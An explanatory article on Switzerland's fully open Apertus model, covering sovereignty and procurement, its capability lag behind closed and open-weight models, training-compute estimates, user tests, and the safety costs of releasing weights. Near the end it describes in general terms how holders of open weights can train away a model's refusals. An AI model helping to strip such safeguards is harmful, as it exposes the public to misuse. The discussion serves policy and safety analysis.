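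The office awarded the contract without inviting other bids, saying that no alternative would work with its existing systems. A paper by the Swiss Federal Chancellery shows that officials had already cited technical dependence to justify a direct award in 2020. Apertus could not have replaced the office's contract, because a language model doesn't provide email or spreadsheets. But a supplier becomes hard to leave once an administration has built its other systems around it, and federal offices are only now choosing their AI suppliers.

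In March 2026, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Call for tenders for the procurement of IT services* (2026) invited bids for data and AI services worth CHF 57 million over the years to 2031. That is nearly three times the Swiss AI Initiative's grant. The government's independence will probably depend more on whether the winning companies build on models it can host itself than on the Action Plan's encouragement.

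### A sovereign model that no country owns

Jaggi calls Apertus "sovereign", for example in the launch statement from Swisscom (2025), a partner of the Swiss AI Initiative. Yet in August 2026, according to the EPFL AI Center, he welcomed its use in "a public-interest AI stack that no single company or country owns". A stack is the full set of layers behind a service.

The two aims conflict if sovereignty means national ownership. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*, the programme of an EPFL conference in November 2026, defines it instead as being able to decide how to build, buy and use AI, and to change provider. The two aims fit together much better under this definition. For countries other than the great powers, the organisers wrote, it means "strategic autonomy, not independence". A country can have strategic autonomy with a shared model, as long as it holds a copy and may modify it. Sharing a supercomputer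 for training is riskier, because the partner that owns it could withdraw access.

Jaggi made the August remark about Current AI, a partnership founded at the 2025 Paris AI summit that is trying to raise 2.5 billion dollars over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. Its first product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus and that contributors built in seven weeks from open-source parts. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to prolong conversations. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent and which tools it is using, and they can delete their data with one click. Current AI and its partners operate the service and manage the data, without EPFL. Alpha Chat's users have therefore switched providers but do not have the control that Jaggi described to ti&m, which requires hosting the model.

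Jaggi also wants countries to share expensive computing power and use it more efficiently. Switzerland already shares computing power on a modest scale, though it still controls who gets access. The Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours in 2026 through calls open to researchers in Europe and beyond, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Apertus's final training run used 6 million. Each team that applies needs at least one key member from a Swiss academic institution.

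Participants at the February summit discussed a coalition they informally called a "NATO of AI". Its members would pool computing power where appropriate and agree on technical standards, but continue to develop their own models. The organisers wanted the next summit to produce recommendations for policymakers and funders. That summit took place in September 2026 under the title "Blueprints for Global Collaboration", according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*.

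People outside the Apertus team have made two related proposals. David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London suggest a "federation of sovereign AIs", in which national projects would share data, infrastructure and research. Joshua Tan, a computer scientist, helped start "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European states created to compete with American manufacturers. Tan told Swissinfo that "no country can compete with Big Tech alone."

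Pooling would help with the shortage of money that Salathé describes and spare countries from repeating one another's work. They would still depend on American chips, at least for now. Participants at the February summit acknowledged that most open projects use the dominant hardware because they would lose performance with the alternatives. The comparison with Airbus is also weak financially, because Airbus sells its aircraft and a fully open model is free to download. Governments would have to keep paying for each new version unless the partners found something else to sell.

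## What does openness cost in capability and in safety?

Jaggi told ti&m that Apertus "may not be quite as powerful" as the leading commercial models. He estimated that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's trail closed models by a few months, and that fully open models trail open-weight ones by another few months. He expects the open-source community to keep narrowing the gap. He has said much less about how releasing a model's weights might reduce safety.

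### How far open models trail closed ones

Evidence from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, supports Jaggi's estimate for open-weight models. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model available and the last date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

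This method favors open models. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch says the true lag may be even longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models.

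Jaggi expects the gap to narrow, but there is little sign of that yet. Epoch's previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated open software, announced in July 2026 that the performance gap had narrowed to "just 3%". This does not imply a lag much shorter than four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. A small difference in an overall score can also hide a large difference on a particular task. When testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%.

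The result also depends on who released a model last. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. It was still nine points behind the closed leader, Claude Fable 5, on the same index. By September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind.

### How far Apertus trails

Epoch gives no separate figure for fully open models, and Jaggi did not tell ti&m how he arrived at his own figure. Apertus was further behind at its launch than "a few months" suggests.

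*Apertus 70B 2509*, the Swiss AI Initiative's model card for the first version of Apertus, reports the model's average score on six tests of common sense and language understanding. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 67.5, level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67.3 and below Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 69.8, both open-weight models from 2024. Llama 3.1 came out just over 13 months before Apertus, so Apertus had only just caught up with an older model of its own size. The six tests leave out programming and mathematics, where Swissinfo found that the 70B model was well behind open-weight models of similar size.

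Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, the company that built Ticino's translation tool, estimates that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. "Two years is enormous in a sector that advances every three months," he told Swissinfo. His company uses Apertus extensively and has no obvious reason to disparage it. Jaggi's "few months" and Magnolfi's two years could both be right if Jaggi meant the best fully open models and Magnolfi meant Apertus alone. But Jaggi was answering a question about whether models like Apertus can compete, so readers could easily have taken his estimate to include it.

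His claim that Apertus is the only modern fully open model of its size also needs correcting. OLMo is too small to be a counterexample, but LLM360, a research project that publishes its models' data and code, released the similarly sized K2 (65 billion parameters) in 2024 and K2-V2 (70 billion) in December 2025. Jaggi could reasonably exclude K2 as no longer modern, but K2-V2 is newer than the first Apertus.

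### Did Apertus lack computing power?

A common rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train a model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. For the larger Apertus, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2 trillion extra tokens for version 1.5 bring the total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴.

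The table compares the first version with Epoch's estimates for other models.

| Model | Release | Type | Training computation (10²⁴ operations) | Relative to Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open-weight | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | Open-weight | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open-weight | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Fully open | 6.3 | 1 |
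| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 (speculative) | 10 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 500 (speculative) | 79 |

American labs had far more computing power, which helps to explain their lead over Apertus. But the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their models with less computation than Apertus used, so a lack of computing power can't explain why Apertus trails those models.

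Part of the explanation is that Apertus uses all 70 billion parameters for every token, while Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion. By the same formula, Alibaba's 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations were enough to train Qwen3-235B on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice Apertus's total. Jaggi has announced a mixture-of-experts design for the next base model, which should similarly reduce the computation needed per token.

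These figures partly support Jaggi's remark to EPFL's magazine in March 2025 that DeepSeek's example suggests a good model can be built without a multinational's resources. DeepSeek trained V3 with about half the computation later used for Apertus. However, the formula covers only a successful training run. It leaves out failed experiments and the pay of engineers who already know which experiments to try. The Apertus team had enough computing power for a much better model, so its model probably fell short because the team lacked experience and had not refined it for long enough after basic training.

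The rules on training data may also have reduced capability. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that being truly open-source means doing without some data, which affects performance. Damiano Binaghi, also of Artificialy, thinks this can lead to a slight gap in quality. A comparison with Qwen can't show how large the effect is, because the two models also differ in design and amount of training.

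### How Apertus performs in use

*Apertus tested* reports mixed results from an early test of the first version by Winkler, a professor at the Nuremberg Institute of Technology. He asked the larger model to explain a search algorithm in French, and it gave an excellent explanation with working code. It also wrongly told him that "strawberry" contains two e's. It translated a passage into Romansh well but could not understand a simple question in the language.

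Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 improves on nearly every benchmark. The smaller model follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. When it works through a problem before answering, its mathematics scores rise by up to 20 points. But it cannot use outside tools in this mode, which makes it less useful as an agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps). Binaghi told Swissinfo that Apertus has not yet caught up with other open-weight models in this kind of work.

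The Zurich agency Liip has published the most informative independent test. Liip's ZüriCityGPT finds passages on the city's website, and a language model writes an answer from them. On 7 August 2026 one person put the same 20 questions to the main service and to a version running on the larger Apertus 1.5. The main service runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its OpenAI family. An automatic system scored the answers from 1 to 6. Liip also scored answers to real users over longer periods.

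| Model | Average on the 20 questions | Real users' questions with a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 4.40 | 40.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 4.70 | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.90 | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.15 | 86.6% |

Luna won six of the 20 comparisons, Apertus won two, and 12 were ties. Liip concluded that the two models' answers are equally good on most questions, which fairly describes the ties. But the results also show Apertus 1.5 behind GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, which fits Magnolfi's estimate of two years.

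The scores compare two complete services rather than the models alone. The Apertus version uses different software to find passages, and Liip gives it half as much text for each answer because Apertus costs about four times as much per token as Luna. Apertus scored 2 when asked in English how old Zurich is, but 6 when asked in German. Liip blames the search software, which seems to struggle to match English questions with German pages. Better search would probably raise Apertus's scores without any change to the model.

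Jaggi told ti&m before the summer update that Apertus had been downloaded 2.5 million times, and by September the count had passed four million. The count is a poor measure of how many people use Apertus, because one developer may download it many times, for example whenever a program sets up a new server, and a company may download it once and serve thousands of people. Oleg Lavrovsky, the community lead, told Swissinfo that he knows of more than 100 versions that others have made from Apertus. Those are better evidence of interest, because each one took someone work to make.

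### A base for others to build on

Lavrovsky tells disappointed users that the team designed Apertus as a foundation for companies, institutions and researchers to adapt, not as a rival to ChatGPT. Imanol Schlag made a similar point to the EPFL AI Center in July 2026, saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". ti&m made a bolder claim in its headline for the interview with Jaggi, calling Apertus "a high-performance alternative to U.S. and Chinese providers".

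Lavrovsky and Schlag have a good answer to complaints that Apertus is a worse chatbot than ChatGPT. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages, and a canton that only needs translation loses little if the model is bad at mathematics. But a developer looking for a model to build on can also download Qwen or Kimi. Apertus therefore has to compete with open-weight models, and Xu and colleagues accept this when they write that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers" and that Apertus "exists to close this gap".

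### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, close an abuser's account and change a safeguard for all users at once. The Apertus team can do none of this once someone has downloaded the model. It also can't withdraw downloaded copies, which protects an office from losing access but lets criminals keep using the model too.

Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Training can change a model's behaviour unintentionally, as EPFL's researchers found when medical training made Apertus much worse at following instructions. Deliberately removing refusals is simpler than teaching a model medicine.

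The safeguards that remain depend on users' goodwill. The Swiss AI Initiative writes in *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the new version's model card, that it currently provides no output filter. Requests to delete personal data take effect through new versions of the weights, which users have to download themselves. A hospital would probably download them, but someone using the model for fraud could keep the old copy indefinitely.

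Before releasing version 1.5, Xu and colleagues tested by hand how it responded to several kinds of misuse, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, sexual abuse and disinformation. Tests like these come close to showing what outsiders can do with a closed model. But if a model's weights are public, someone can train away its refusals, so testers also have to find out what it can do after that.

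This is why the contents of the training data matter for safety. If a model never learned something dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal it, although someone with the right material could still teach it to the model. Outsiders can check Apertus's training data for dangerous material but not Qwen's, so a fully open model has an advantage over an open-weight one in this respect.

### What defenders gain

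Open models give the same access to people who protect computer systems and people who attack them. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that open models such as Apertus could help defend against cyberattacks that are becoming faster and more autonomous, but that criminals can exploit the same abilities. A city's IT office may not want to send details of an unrepaired weakness to a foreign company, and it can avoid doing so by running its own copy of a model. Researchers can also use the weights to study what happens inside a model when an attack gets past its safeguards, which they can't do through a company's chat window. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists security and auditability among the reasons organisations adopt open models, though the Initiative exists to promote open source.

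Attackers and defenders with access to the same model do not necessarily benefit equally. An attacker needs to find one weakness, while the city has to find and repair all of them, often in old software that it cannot easily switch off. The balance probably varies with the kind of misuse. In computer security, defenders can at least use the model to find faults before attackers do. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, giving hospitals the same model would do little to offset the harm.

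The best argument for releasing Apertus is that it adds very little to what criminals already have. They can download Kimi or DeepSeek, which are more capable, so withholding Apertus would deprive Swiss offices and researchers of it without stopping anyone determined to do harm. This argument works well for a model of middling capability but is much weaker for the best open model, because releasing that model does give criminals something new.

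Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had recently "debated a ban" on open models "and declined it". A ban on American releases would not have applied to most of the popular open models. Mozilla lists the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Eight of the ten had downloadable weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

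### If the gap closes

ti&m asked Jaggi what the team does to prevent abuse, such as users generating harmful content. He replied that hallucinations had decreased, then turned to the question of whose values a model should follow. He did not describe any measure against deliberate misuse, and he does not appear to have given a detailed answer elsewhere.

Jaggi can manage without one for now, because Apertus is weaker than other models that anyone can download. But he wants to close that gap, and the team's reassurance will weaken as its models improve. The delay between closed and open models also has some value for safety. If a closed lab discovers that its newest model is dangerously good at something, then going by Epoch's figures, defenders probably have four to six months before an open-weight model can do the same. Apertus would shorten that time only if it overtook Kimi and Qwen.

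A model that trails a small OpenAI system from 2024 is a long way from that, so the team has time to decide what it would do. It could publish in advance which abilities would stop it from releasing a model's weights, and test for them after removing the model's refusals. If a model had one of those abilities, the team could still publish the code and most of the data, and let selected researchers study the weights under supervision. Those researchers would then have to ask for permission, which Jaggi has said nobody should have to do.
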